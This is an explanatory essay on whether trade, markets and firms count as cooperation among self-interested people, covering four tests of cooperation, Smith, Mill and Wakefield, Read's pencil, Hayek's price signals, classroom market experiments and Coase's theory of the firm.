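# Whether Firms, Trade and Markets Count as Cooperation When People Act from Self-Interest

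## What "cooperation" means and how economists came to use the word

Economists have long described trade, and the firms that carry it on, as forms of cooperation. In their account, strangers supply one another with food, clothes and tools for their own reasons, without affection and mostly without orders. Some critics reject the word because they think markets only coordinate the actions of people who never act together. Others reject it because they think many of those people have little choice about taking part, or that self-interest alone could not sustain the arrangement. The disagreement is partly about how markets work, but a surprising amount of it is about what counts as cooperation.

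In a single sale, a seller makes a good for 6 and sells it for 8 to a buyer who values it at 10. The seller gains 2, the price less the cost, and the buyer gains 2, the value less the price. Neither cares how the other fares, so it is unclear whether they have cooperated.

### Four tests

Whether firms, trade and markets count as cooperation depends on which of four tests a writer applies, and writers often don't say which one they are using. The benefit test requires that each party gain, the intention test that the parties share an aim, the temptation test that each resist a chance to cheat, and the sacrifice test that each give something up for the other's sake.

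Most economists who call trade cooperative have the benefit test in mind. An interaction is mutually beneficial if each party ends up better off, by their own judgment, than they would have been without it. The sale easily meets this test, as would a sale at any price between 6 and 10. At 9.50 the seller gains 3.50 and the buyer only 0.50, but the sale still qualifies because the test doesn't require fairness. Timothy Taylor takes roughly this view in a 2015 essay for Econlib. He defines cooperation as a situation in which people seek win-win outcomes from working together, and he counts every voluntary sale as a cooperative decision. Cooperation in this sense doesn't require warmth. Taylor describes Steve Jobs as tactless and harsh, yet millions of people cooperated with his company by buying its products.

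Taylor also holds that "involuntary cooperation" is a contradiction in terms, so his version of the benefit test requires that nobody be coerced, meaning made to act by force or threat. The definition of mutual benefit already rules out the plainest case, robbery, because it compares each person's outcome with no interaction at all. A robber's victim does better to hand over the wallet than to be shot, but worse than if the robber had never turned up. Cases are harder when nobody threatens anyone but the buyer or worker has nowhere else to go, and writers dispute whether a lack of alternatives amounts to coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Markets* (2013) traces much of the quarrel over market freedom to the similar question of whether only the state's coercive rules infringe a person's freedom, or whether obstacles arising from countless decisions by people who never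 heard of that person do too.

The intention test comes from a different tradition. *Altruistic behaviors and cooperation among gifted adolescents*, a psychology paper, cites the philosopher Tuomela for the idea that people cooperate when they collaborate to achieve a common goal. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs have what philosophers call a shared intention, an aim they hold together and know they hold together. The buyer and seller are harder to classify. One wants the good and the other wants the money, which seem to be two separate aims. But both want the exchange to go through, and each knows the other wants it, so someone who considers the sale cooperation can point to a limited common goal. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether that goal is enough for cooperation.

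Game theorists and experimenters tend to reach for the temptation test, because the situations they study are social dilemmas: each person gains by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute. Suppose that two people may each put 4 into a common pot, which then grows by half before they split it equally. If both contribute, the pot goes from 8 to 12, and each takes out 6 and is 2 up. If only one contributes, the pot goes from 4 to 6 and each takes out 3, so the contributor has lost 1 and the other has gained 3 for nothing. Whatever the other person does, keeping the 4 pays better by 1. To contribute is therefore to turn down a sure private gain, and many researchers keep the word "cooperate" mainly for that. The sale contains nothing of the kind. With the good and the money changing hands at the same moment, neither side has a chance to cheat and so neither has a temptation to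 resist. (If the buyer paid first and the good came a month later, things would be different.)

The remaining test, the cost test, is really a test for altruism, since it requires bearing a cost for someone else's benefit without counting on a return. The sale fails this test. The seller bears a cost of 6 and the buyer benefits, but the seller counted on getting the 8 and would otherwise have kept the good.

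So two people can agree on every fact about the sale and still disagree about whether it was cooperation, because one is asking about gains and the other about aims or sacrifices. The tests also don't rank conduct by how admirable it is, so whether trade is cooperation is a separate question from whether it is good. Taylor points out that firms cooperate to raise prices and that criminals cooperate by refusing to inform on each other. If every seller of the good agrees to charge 9.50, they all benefit, they knowingly share an intention, and each resists the temptation to undercut the rest. Their cartel passes three of the tests, while the honest sale clearly passes one, yet the cartel costs every buyer 1.50.

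### Cooperation without altruism

In ordinary speech a cooperative person is an obliging one, so people tend to associate cooperation with sacrifice. Biologists, who have to explain helpful behaviour in bacteria as well as in people, use the word more widely. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) tries to clarify the field's vocabulary, starting from a scheme by the evolutionary theorist W. D. Hamilton that sorts behaviour by its effect on the actor and the recipient. Behaviour is mutually beneficial if both gain, altruistic if the actor loses and the recipient gains, selfish if the actor gains and the recipient loses, and spiteful if both lose. West and colleagues define cooperation to include all altruistic behaviour and some mutually beneficial behaviour. By this definition, a trade that involved no sacrifice was not altruistic, but it may still have been cooperation.

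West and colleagues add that costs and benefits are counted over a whole lifetime and in absolute terms, not relative to other individuals nearby. In 1971 Robert Trivers gave the name "reciprocal altruism" to animals taking turns at helping. Because the helper gives something up now but benefits later, West and colleagues classify this behaviour as mutual benefit and regret the name. The seller's outlay of 6, which brings back 8, is mutual benefit for the same reason.

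The rule about absolute gains also prevents a subtler confusion, in which someone who gains less than a partner is taken for an altruist. West and colleagues describe a pair in which one member gives up some amount to produce three times as much benefit, which the two share equally. If the contributor gives up 4, the benefit is 12 and each gets 6, so the contributor gains 2 and the partner, who did nothing, gains 6. Some theorists call this "weak altruism" because the contributor ends up behind the partner. But the contributor still does better than by doing nothing, so selfish motives would be enough to produce the behaviour. (The common pot described earlier posed a dilemma only because it grew by half; if it tripled, people would gain by contributing.) Similarly, a seller who accepts 6.50 for the good gains 0.50 while the buyer gains 3.50, which may be poor bargaining but is not altruism.

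But West and colleagues do not count every mutual benefit as cooperation, for a reason that bears on markets. An elephant's dung feeds the dung beetle, and the elephant benefits from getting rid of it, yet it seems silly to say that they cooperate. The definition therefore also requires that natural selection favour the behaviour at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Two species of bacteria that happen to live on each other's waste do not meet this condition, but they would if one evolved to produce more waste because this helped the other flourish and produce more in return.

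The condition applies fairly well to the sale, as long as we remember that biologists count offspring and economists count what people themselves want. A shop whose lit window helps passers-by find their keys is like the elephant. The help is a by-product, since the shop would light the window anyway. The seller in the 6-8-10 sale is more like the second pair of bacteria. The seller makes the good to the buyer's liking because the buyer will pay 8 only for something that benefits him. The seller would gain nothing from a good that nobody valued above 6, so a sensible seller would stop making it. The seller serves the buyer on purpose, but does so for the money rather than for the buyer's welfare.

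Self-interest here means acting for one's own ends, which may include the good of people one cares about. A woman who sells cakes to pay for her brother's operation is self-interested in this sense, though hardly selfish. If she is an ordinary trader, she has no particular concern for the person buying the cake. In *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910), the English economist Philip Wicksteed called this lack of interest in the good of the person one is trading with "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". He thought that non-tuism, not egoism, made a relation economic. He argued that people serve one another's immediate purposes in order to further their own, and that the arrangement is the same whether their own purposes are generous or mean.

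Wicksteed also saw an advantage in this that we would miss if we judged cooperation by intention. Trading partners need not care about the same things, so a person can work with those who have the right skills and resources, and pursue their deeper purposes with entirely different people. If people had to share purposes before they could be of use to each other, they would need to find partners who had both the same purposes and the right skills and resources, and they would usually fail.

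Non-tuism describes a relation, not human nature. People do trade with friends and go easy on them. Khalil (2025), in *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity*, stresses that economic theory does not require selfishness either. Economists ask how someone can best serve their ends, whatever those are, and the question applies as well to choosing flowers for a friend in hospital as to choosing a supplier. Khalil's larger claim is that scholars have used "cooperation" for at least ten different things. These include exchange for payment, altruism, gifts, repaying favours, submission to a more powerful party, and saving money, which he treats as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. When the word is used this broadly, calling a sale cooperation conveys very little information. But he is surely right to distinguish exchange from altruism, and many bad arguments on both sides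 come from confusing the two.

### From Smith's coat to Mill's

Economists have used the word since their discipline began. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a chapter on the division of labour, in which he described a pin workshop. Ten men who split the work could make upwards of 48,000 pins a day, while one untrained man working alone could certainly not have made twenty. Smith then turned to a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat, which he called the product of the joint labour of many workers, including a shepherd, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver, the sailors who fetched the dyes and the miners who dug the ore for the shears. Without "the assistance and co-operation of many thousands", he concluded, the poorest person in a civilised country would go without even such simple comforts. Smith did not defend his use of the word, although most of those thousands had never met.

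In the next chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith asked how anyone gets so many people to help. A person in civilised society needs "the cooperation and assistance of great multitudes", but a whole life is barely long enough to make a few friends. So people appeal to the self-love of others and offer them something in return. In a famous line a few sentences later, Smith wrote that we owe our dinner not to "the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker" but to their regard for their own interest. In context, the line explains how cooperation on that scale is possible, though quoted alone it can sound like a dismissal of cooperation. He also wrote that it was vain to expect help from benevolence *only*, which leaves room for some benevolence.

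In the same chapter, Smith describes two greyhounds running down a hare. They seem to work together, each turning the hare towards the other. Smith denied that they really do, since they have no contract and their passions merely happen to fall on the same object at the same time. His remarks suggest that what counted for him was agreement, which the baker and the customer have even though, on the face of it, their aims differ.

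Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies in Australia and New Zealand, turned Smith's passing word into a technical term. He published an annotated edition of *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the wealth of nations* between 1835 and 1840 and, as Gillig recounts in *Marx and Mill on "Systematic Colonization" and the Critique of Political Economy*, wanted "co-operation" to replace "division of labour". Wakefield used the term broadly. In a note that The Spectator quoted in its review of July 1835, he wrote that there is "combination of labour, or cooperation" if anyone produces food for another. The reviewer was not much impressed by the new vocabulary and thought the difference "chiefly one of terms", since Smith and his followers had varied their wording freely.

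In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill included a chapter called "Of Co-operation, or the Combination of Labour", where he credited Wakefield with finding the more fundamental principle beneath the division of labour. He quotes Wakefield at length on the distinction between simple and complex cooperation. In simple cooperation, several people help each other with the same job, such as lifting a weight, felling a tree or getting the hay in before the rain. Wakefield wrote that two men working together will do more at such tasks than four, or even sixteen, each working alone. In complex cooperation, people help each other by doing different jobs, as when one group raises more food than it needs, another makes more clothes than it needs, and they exchange the surplus.

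The two kinds of cooperation also differ in whether the participants notice them. People hauling on one rope can see that they are cooperating. Hardly any of the vast number of people who practise complex cooperation are aware of it, because they work at different times and places, and it takes some thought to see the connection. Mill, like Smith, used the example of a coat. Its makers cooperate "without knowledge of one another or previous understanding", and all the people who grew their food and built their houses have also combined their labour with the rest, "however unconsciously".

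Wakefield's example of simple cooperation is two greyhounds, which he says will kill more hares running together than four running separately. Smith had used two greyhounds as an example of animals not acting in concert, because they had no agreement. Wakefield looked instead at how many hares they caught. (He did not explain how this fits with his claim that those who practise simple cooperation are always conscious of it.) Once the catch is what matters, it is a short step to saying that people cooperate whenever their separate efforts yield more together, whatever they know or intend. Mill took that step but kept the language of shared intention. He wrote of a "real, though unexpressed, concert" between the growers of food and the makers of clothes, and he quoted a passage from Wakefield in which the two groups "virtually" form themselves into one for a "common object". This account depends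 heavily on the words "unexpressed" and "virtually", which a critic would challenge.

One complication is that, as Gillig notes, complex cooperation covers the division of labour inside a workshop as well as the division between trades. Smith's ten pin-makers do different jobs, so their cooperation is complex, yet they work in one room and can hardly fail to notice that they are making pins together. Whether people know they are cooperating seems to depend less on whether their jobs differ than on whether they can see one another. Smith made nearly the same point when he wrote that a spectator can see all the workers in a small trade at once, but not all those in a large one. A modern firm, unlike the market for coats, resembles the pin workshop in this respect.

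Mill also took complex cooperation seriously because it can lead people to produce more. He imagined neighbouring families who each grow their own food and make their own rough clothes. They have little reason to grow more, since nobody is there to buy it. Then artisans arrive with tools and a year's provisions, and begin to make things the families want. To pay for these goods, the families work harder, buy better tools and grow a surplus. The exchange leads to new food being grown, as well as moving existing goods to people who like them better. The 6-8-10 sale works the same way if the seller makes the good to order. Without the buyer, the seller would not make the good, and there would be no gain of 4 for them to divide.

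Neither man thought that cooperation of this kind would always happen on its own. Wakefield feared that settlers in the colonies would scatter, each to a private plot, so he proposed that the British government sell land at a "sufficient price", high enough that newcomers would have to work for wages for some years before they could buy. Karl Marx took this as an admission that the state had to create wage labour by shutting people out of the land. Marx accepted the word "cooperation", and in his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* he treated the division of labour as a developed form of it. But he described the workers as cooperating "under the command of capital", and people have complained ever since that much economic cooperation is forced.

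Mill backed Wakefield's plan because he thought every settler gains by taking more land than they can farm, though all would do better if none did. Gillig likens this to the prisoner's dilemma. "It is the interest of each to do what is good for all," Mill wrote, "but only if others will do likewise." He proposed a law as the remedy. Mill thus believed that strangers can cooperate from self-interest without knowing it, but that self-interest will sometimes wreck cooperation unless somebody changes the rules.

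Economists today who follow Smith and Mill hold that prices and firms let self-interested people cooperate on an enormous scale. Their best-known example is Milton Friedman's pencil, which is made by strangers who never meet. Others say that markets achieve coordination, in which many people's actions fit together whether or not anyone intends the overall result, and reserve "cooperation" for people who knowingly act together. Some writers take a middle position and regard even a small trade as a joint act that both sides intend for their mutual benefit. More political critics ask how many of the participants could have refused. These groups disagree about whether cooperation needs a shared intention, what counts as coercion, how much cooperation self-interest can sustain when people can gain by cheating, and whether economics gives cooperation the recognition it deserves.

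## Friedman's pencil: cooperation through prices

The best-known example of cooperation through markets is a wooden pencil. Most people associate it with the economist Milton Friedman, who took it, with full credit, from Leonard Read, the founder of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation. Read (1958) wrote *I, Pencil* in the voice of a Mongol 482 pencil from the Eberhard Faber company recounting its family tree.

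The wood is cedar from northern California and Oregon. Loggers need saws, trucks and rope to harvest it, so the family tree includes the miners and steelworkers behind the saws, the growers of hemp for the rope, and everyone who had a hand in the coffee at the logging camp. A mill in San Leandro cuts the logs into slats, using power from a dam for which other men poured the concrete. The graphite comes from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and the factory mixes it with clay from Mississippi. Miners of zinc and copper supply the brass band that holds the eraser. The eraser's working ingredient is factice, a rubber-like substance that manufacturers make from sulphur chloride and rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies. (The rubber only binds it together.)

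Read claims that no single person knows how to make a pencil, although American factories were producing about one and a half billion a year. He says this is true even of the pencil company's president, who contributes only a sliver of the necessary know-how. The claim depends on starting from the forest and the mine, since a few people at the factory presumably know how to turn slats, graphite and brass into pencils. Read expected this objection and insisted on counting everyone, down to the coffee pickers in Brazil. He adds that none of these people does the job because he wants a pencil, and some have never seen one. They work to get other things they want, and no "master mind" directs their work.

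Read's pencil is like Mill's coat, with more ingredients. Like Mill, Read doesn't really explain how so many strangers coordinate their work. He credits the invisible hand, says that only God could make a pencil, and asks for faith in free people. His essay doesn't discuss prices, so it doesn't explain how a logger in Oregon finds out how much cedar a factory across the country needs.

Friedman and Friedman (1980) supplied the missing explanation in *Free to Choose*, which retells the pencil story at the start. The pencil's makers, they wrote, live in many lands, practise different religions and "may even hate one another", yet still cooperate. They added that someone who buys a pencil exchanges a little of his own services for the tiny amount that each of the thousands contributed. Friedman (1999), in *Friedman on “I, Pencil” & the Invisible Hand*, sums up the idea behind Adam Smith's "invisible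 hand" as "the possibility of cooperation without coercion".

### The argument in steps

The Friedmans approach the pencil by way of an army. A general orders a colonel, who orders a major, and so on down to the private, which is one method of coordinating a large number of people. But no general knows enough to direct every private's movements, so soldiers have to use their own judgment, and even an army relies partly on what the Friedmans call voluntary cooperation. They thought the same was true of the Soviet Union. Farm workers' private plots there took up less than 1 percent of the agricultural land, yet reportedly produced nearly a third of the output. (The Friedmans suspected that some of this produce really came from the government farms.)

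So in the Friedmans' vocabulary, cooperation is one way of coordinating people, and command is the other. What makes it cooperation is that people take part voluntarily, and they needn't have a common aim. With that understood, the argument from the pencil runs roughly as follows:

1. People make a voluntary exchange only if each side expects to gain from it.
2. A pencil comes out of a very long chain of voluntary exchanges, from the logger's job to the sale in the shop.
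3. Prices fit these exchanges together, so that people get something none of them could have made alone, although nobody directs the whole.
4. People who fit their efforts together through voluntary exchange, to the gain of each, are cooperating.
5. Therefore the makers and buyers of pencils cooperate, without altruism, orders or a shared purpose.

The Friedmans regard the first premise as the key insight of *The Wealth of Nations*, and blame most economic fallacies on forgetting it. It is hard to deny, but it concerns what people expect. Someone who buys a pencil that snaps on first use expected to gain and didn't, so the exchange was voluntary but not mutually beneficial. People who buy the same thing every week make this mistake less often than people who buy a house. Anyone who doubts that the loggers and miners were free to refuse, or who thinks the state contributed a great deal, can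 challenge the second premise. Managers also give orders within the factory, so "nobody gives orders" is true only of the chain as a whole. The third premise is a claim about how prices work, which economists have tested.

The fourth premise turns a description of markets into a claim about cooperation, and anyone who thinks cooperation requires a shared aim will reject it. The Friedmans' best support for it is a comparison with science. Scholars draw on one another's work and publish their own findings, largely to earn the esteem of their peers. Nobody plans the result, and most contributors never meet, yet few people would object to calling science a worldwide cooperative effort. If an unplanned, self-interested exchange of ideas can count as cooperation, it seems arbitrary to say that an exchange of graphite for wages can't.

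The comparison is good but incomplete, because scientists usually know whose work they are building on and often care about the same question, whereas the graphite miner may not know that the pencil exists. The Friedmans would probably regard his ignorance as an advantage. They say the buyer of a loaf doesn't know whether a white man or a black man grew the wheat, so people can cooperate peacefully in one part of life while going their own way in everything else. Wicksteed had made a similar point about trading partners who don't share purposes. If cooperation required people to know and approve of one another, there would be far less of it, and much of what remained would be between people of the same religion or race.

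### How a price moves cedar

The classic defence of the third premise is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an essay by Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who later won a Nobel Prize. Hayek argued that the main economic problem is to make use of knowledge that no one person has. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily and lose much of their meaning in statistics, so a central board could not collect them in time to act on them. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions. But this person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, or his plans won't fit with everyone else's.

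Hayek argued that people in a market need to know remarkably little to adjust to a change in supply or demand. Suppose people find a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails. Hayek thought it very significant that it doesn't matter which. Either way, tin becomes more expensive and its users economise. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, as do the substitutes for those, and so people who will never hear about the original event also adjust. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people, whom nobody could identify after months of investigation, should use less of a scarce material without an order from anyone. He claimed only that "they move in the right direction", not that they adjust perfectly.

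A price change like this is a price signal, meaning it leads people to use or supply more or less of something without knowing the cause. According to the Friedmans, prices transmit information, give people an incentive to act on it, and determine the distribution of income, or who gets how much of the product. A small market for cedar illustrates all three functions.

If a unit of cedar costs P, pencil makers want 120 − 10P units a month, and other users, who make chests and fences, want 80 − 10P. Suppliers offer 20P. Demand equals supply when 200 − 20P = 20P, so the price is 5. Suppliers sell 100 units, 70 to pencil makers and 30 to other users.

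Then school enrolment rises, and pencil makers want 160 − 10P units of cedar. If the price stayed at 5, they would want 110 units and other users would still want 30, but suppliers would offer only 100, leaving buyers 40 units short. Pencil makers therefore offer more, and the price rises until total demand, 240 − 20P, equals supply, 20P, at a price of 6. Suppliers now offer 120 units, and other users cut back from 30 to 20. Pencil makers get 100 units, 30 more than before. Of those 30, 20 come from extra logging and 10 from the makers of chests and fences.

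The chest maker in this example knows only that cedar costs 6. Friedman and Friedman remark that wood producers would respond in the same way if the pencils were for filling in 14,000 new government forms. Producers do need some idea of whether the higher price will last, and for goods traded on organised exchanges they can look at the price for future delivery. Prices also carry information from suppliers to consumers. If a forest fire destroys cedar, pencils become more expensive, and people wear them down to a shorter stub before throwing them away.

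The incentive comes from the same number. Suppliers log the easiest trees first, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A tree that costs 5.80 to fell and haul isn't worth cutting at a price of 5, but it is at 6. On the other side of the market, the 10 units that chest and fence makers give up were worth between 5 and 6 to them, while the extra 30 units are worth between 6 and 9 to pencil makers. Every unit that moves goes to someone willing to pay more for it. (Willingness to pay isn't the same as need. A poor school may want pencils badly and still lose the cedar to someone making an expensive chest.)

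The price also redistributes income. Suppliers took in 500 a month before enrolment rose and 720 afterwards, which leaves them 110 better off after the cost of the extra logging. The Friedmans think it is impossible to keep the information and incentives while removing this effect. They give the example of Red Adair, who capped runaway oil wells and might have done it once for excitement, but would hardly have made a career of it if his income had been the same either way. They accept that prices may affect incomes without completely determining them, so their argument allows a government to tax some of the suppliers' 110, but not to take all of it and still expect the extra cedar.

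The makers of chests and fences are worse off by about 25. They pay 20 more for the units they still buy and lose gains of about 5 on the units they give up. Each purchase they make is still mutually beneficial, because they prefer cedar at 6 to no cedar. But they compete with the pencil makers for the same wood and never trade with them, so the argument's first premise, which concerns the two sides of an exchange, doesn't cover the relationship between the two groups.

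The chest makers "cooperated" with the schools, if at all, only in the sense that their actions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* uses the word this broadly, describing cooperation that evolves among people who need not be aware of one another's existence. Hayek himself wrote in the 1945 essay that prices "coördinate the separate actions of different people", which seems a better description of the chest makers. The Friedmans' case is much stronger for the loggers, mills, factories and shops, who trade with one another and all gain by it.

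### Markets in the classroom

The algebra shows that a price of 6 would balance the cedar market, but it doesn't show that real traders would find that price. They can't see each other's demand and supply schedules, and each wants a better price. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Vernon Smith (1962) reported ten experiments on this question, mostly with students.

He divided each class at random into buyers and sellers, and gave everyone a card with a private number. A buyer's card showed the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card showed the least he could accept. Each trader was to treat the difference between that number and the price he traded at as profit. Traders raised their hands and called out bids and offers to the whole room, and anyone on the other side could accept. In most of the experiments each trader could make only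 one deal in a round. After five or ten minutes the round ended, and the next one opened with the same cards.

In one of these markets, the buyers' limits ran down from $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers' limits ran up from 75 cents in the same steps. Supply and demand theory predicts six trades at a price of $2.00, for a total gain of $7.50. The rules didn't guarantee this outcome. Vernon Smith noted that the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on, in which case everyone would have traded without gaining anything. The average price actually went from $1.80 in the first round to $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03 in the next four, with between five and seven trades in each.

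Prices moved strongly towards the prediction in eight of the ten markets. One of them also resembled the cedar example. A graduate economics class had settled within a couple of cents of the predicted price, $3.125, when Smith gave the buyers new cards with higher limits, which raised the predicted price to $3.45. The sellers could see that something had changed, but they learned the direction only from the bids. The average price overshot to $3.68, and two sellers whose costs should have kept them out of the market made a sale. In the following round the average fell to $3.52, and those sellers no longer traded. The number of trades rose from between 9 and 11 a round before the change to the predicted 12.

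In one of the two exceptions, all the sellers had the same limit, $3.10, and they held out together for about 20 cents more. (When Smith later tried this design with real money, including 5 cents for making a deal, the price fell to $3.10.) In the other, only sellers could quote prices, as in most shops. Buyers who had paid too much in the first round refused high offers afterwards, and prices stayed slightly below the prediction. Smith concluded that even small markets tend towards the predicted price, provided the traders don't collude and all bids, offers and deals are public. Much of the real pencil trade goes through private contracts, so it doesn't meet the second condition very well.

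Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* describes a far larger test, published in 2020. The economist Colin Camerer and his co-workers collected results from some 2,000 classroom markets on MobLab, an online platform where instructors run standard economic games. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and theory predicted 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114. Over about 9,000 rounds in ten countries and regions, prices started on average around 15 percent above the prediction and settled within 2 percent of it.

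Caltech's claim that the economists "always got the same results" is roughly true of the prices, but the gains varied a lot. Students captured 81.5 percent of the possible gains on average, from about 73 percent in England to 86 percent in Spain. Some very inefficient rounds pulled the average below the median. About half of the loss came from trades that should have happened and didn't, and the rest from traders who should have stayed out, such as a high-cost seller who found a careless buyer. Most classes played only one or two rounds, usually without money at stake.

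MobLab also offers a bargaining game in which one student proposes how to divide a sum and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second student rejects it, neither gets anything. Students most often offered exactly half, and some rejected low offers. The market results therefore don't show that students are indifferent to fairness, because in an open auction someone who refuses a deal as unfair mostly just loses it to another trader. Self-interest is enough to explain the prices, but other motives could be present without changing them much.

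Student markets are an artificial test of Hayek's ideas, because he was interested in experienced people with local knowledge. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022), in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, reviewed field experiments, which recruit from outside the usual pool of students and include some professional traders. Vernon Smith gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the idea that people can realise the gains from trade when information is scattered and nobody directs the market. The field experiments supported it overall, but there were exceptions, including settings in which experienced traders or more widely available price information made it harder to realise the gains. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also cite a theorem which implies that a market can be competitive with as few as two active buyers and two active sellers.

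All these experiments leave out some ordinary difficulties. The good is imaginary, so it can't be shoddy, and the experimenter enforces every bargain. The results support the third premise for markets in which nobody can cheat.

### Bidders that cannot think

If people can find the right price without caring about one another, how much intelligence do they need to find it? Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tried to find out in 1993. According to a review by Ladley, they compared markets of 12 graduate business students with markets of 12 "zero-intelligence" computer programs. The programs chose their bids at random, had no memory or strategy, and ignored earlier prices.

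The only restriction Gode and Sunder put on some of the programs was that they could not trade at a loss. A buying program picked a random bid between zero and its limit, and a selling program picked a random asking price above its cost. With that restriction, the programs captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains. By the end of a round, their prices also converged on the prediction almost as precisely as the students' prices did.

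Suppose a seller asks 6.50 and two programs want to buy, one with a limit of 10 and the other with a limit of 7. If each bids a random amount up to its limit, with every amount equally likely, the first will bid at least 6.50 about 35 percent of the time and the second only about 7 percent of the time. The program that values the good more is therefore about five times as likely to get it on any one try. Sellers with low costs have an advantage for the same reason. Deals therefore go mostly to the buyers who value the good most and the sellers who can supply it at the lowest cost, even though the programs choose their prices at random.

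Some human trading looks a bit like this. Camerer's group found that when the price rose from one deal to the next, it tended to fall at the following deal, and vice versa, about as strongly as it would with random bidding. In smaller markets, the students behaved more as if they were thinking strategically.

Later work has made the original result look less general. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates it, but shows that it depends crucially on a trading rule that let a program draw another bid whenever one came to nothing. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these extra tries and finds that the ban on losses is no longer enough for efficiency, and that learning then helps a great deal. The random bidders had done well partly because they had so many tries. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*,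 says that some market outcomes are robust while others are sensitive to the traders' intelligence.

Even with these qualifications, the experiment supports Friedman's account of how markets achieve their results. It suggests that they do so mostly through prices, or more exactly through a system of open bids in which the best terms win and nobody accepts a loss. The ban on losses builds the first premise of the pencil argument into the computer program. If traders only refuse bad deals, a well-designed market can still produce most of the possible gains from trade, without altruism, orders or even much intelligence.

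A critic who thinks cooperation requires a shared intention can point out that random-number generators don't intend anything. If they can produce the gains, then the gains aren't evidence that the people in a market are doing anything together. Friedman could reply that he only said people in a market benefit one another voluntarily, not that they have a cooperative state of mind.

The programs are a slightly unfair comparison for human traders. A random bidder fails the biologists' condition that help must occur partly because it benefits the recipient, since its bids don't depend on what anyone else wants. A cedar supplier who logs 20 more units because pencil makers will pay for them comes much closer to meeting that condition.

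### Where prices mislead

A chest maker who sees the price of cedar rise from 5 to 6 assumes that cedar has become scarcer or that someone else needs it more. The price would also rise to 6 if enrolment had never risen but the suppliers had formed a cartel and agreed to sell only 80 units, because buyers want 200 − 20P units in total. The makers of chests and fences would again cut back from 30 units to 20, as they did for the schools. This time, though, pencil makers would also cut back, from 70 to 60, and the other 20 units would stay in the forest. The suppliers would gain 70 and the buyers would lose 90.

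Friedman and Friedman discuss the oil cartel OPEC, which quadrupled the price of oil in 1973. They say the new price conveyed only that a group of countries had succeeded in fixing prices. Consumers economised on oil as though supplies were running out. Each sale at the cartel's price still left the buyer better off than going without, so a market can pass the benefit test in every exchange and still waste a good part of the possible gains.

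Price controls cause the opposite problem. If the government holds cedar at 5 when enrolment rises, buyers want 140 units and suppliers offer 100. The price gives suppliers no reason to log more or chest makers to use less, so queues, favours or official allocation determine who goes without. The Friedmans blame such controls for the long lines at American petrol stations in 1974 and 1979, and note that Germany and Japan had no such lines although they imported all their oil. They say there was "one reason and one reason only". A comparison of three countries can't prove that, but we would expect such a shortage from the cedar example. Controls do benefit buyers who manage to get cedar at 5, since they save 1 on each unit. Erratic inflation also interferes with price signals, by making it hard for a supplier to tell whether cedar has become more valuable or all prices have risen.

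The pencil argument is weakest when a price leaves out a cost altogether. Suppose logging washes soil into a river, and each unit of cedar costs the people downstream 1. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the trade. At the original price of 5, suppliers and buyers trade 100 units. They gain almost nothing from the last unit, while the people downstream lose 1. If the price included the damage, buyers would pay 5.50 and take only 90 units.

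The Friedmans accept that markets can impose costs on third parties. Their example is a furnace whose smoke dirties the shirt collars of passers-by. These people might put up with the smoke for a payment, but the owner can't feasibly find and compensate them. The Friedmans say such people have had "involuntary exchanges imposed on them". They also point out that some effects are pleasant, as when strangers enjoy a beautiful garden for nothing. But they are wary of asking the government to step in, because its measures impose costs on third parties too, and they want whoever proposes a measure to bear the burden of proof. They argue that if private people can't work out who is harming whom, officials will find it difficult as well.

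That objection is stronger against compensating victims one by one than against a simple charge. A charge of 1 on each unit of cedar would reduce logging to 90 units without anyone having to list the people downstream. The government would still have to estimate the damage, and could get it badly wrong. Without a measure like these, every exchange from the forest to the pencil shop may benefit both sides while the people along the river lose 100 a month.

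## Firms as cooperation without altruism

In the pencil argument, the factory is one link in a long chain of exchanges, but the people inside it mostly don't trade with one another. The woman who fits the erasers works for a wage, and a foreman tells her what to do next. She doesn't buy unfinished pencils from the man who shapes the wood and sell them to the packers. If prices can coordinate the work of loggers in Oregon and graphite miners in Ceylon, it isn't obvious why she needs a foreman to coordinate hers.

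Economists usually explain firms without relying on altruism. They argue, roughly, that people accept a common management because they would be worse off dealing with one another one transaction at a time. Some critics reply that contracts and self-interest can't explain how well people in firms work together. Others argue that a workplace run by orders is a poor example of cooperation.

### The cost of using prices

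In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase noted that his colleagues used prices to explain how markets allocate resources and managers' decisions to explain how firms do, without saying why the explanation should change. Within a firm, a workman changes departments because someone orders him to, whatever has happened to relative prices. Coase quoted D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation". Robertson used "co-operation" for the market, even though nobody there intends the overall result, and "power" for firms, where people work side by side.

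Coase first considered some simpler explanations for why firms exist. If people liked taking orders, they would accept lower pay to have a boss, but most seem to value being their own master. If people liked giving orders, they would pay to be bosses, but most bosses expect a salary. A sales tax gives firms a reason to grow, because it applies to what they buy from others and not to what they make themselves. However, Coase doubted that such rules had created firms.

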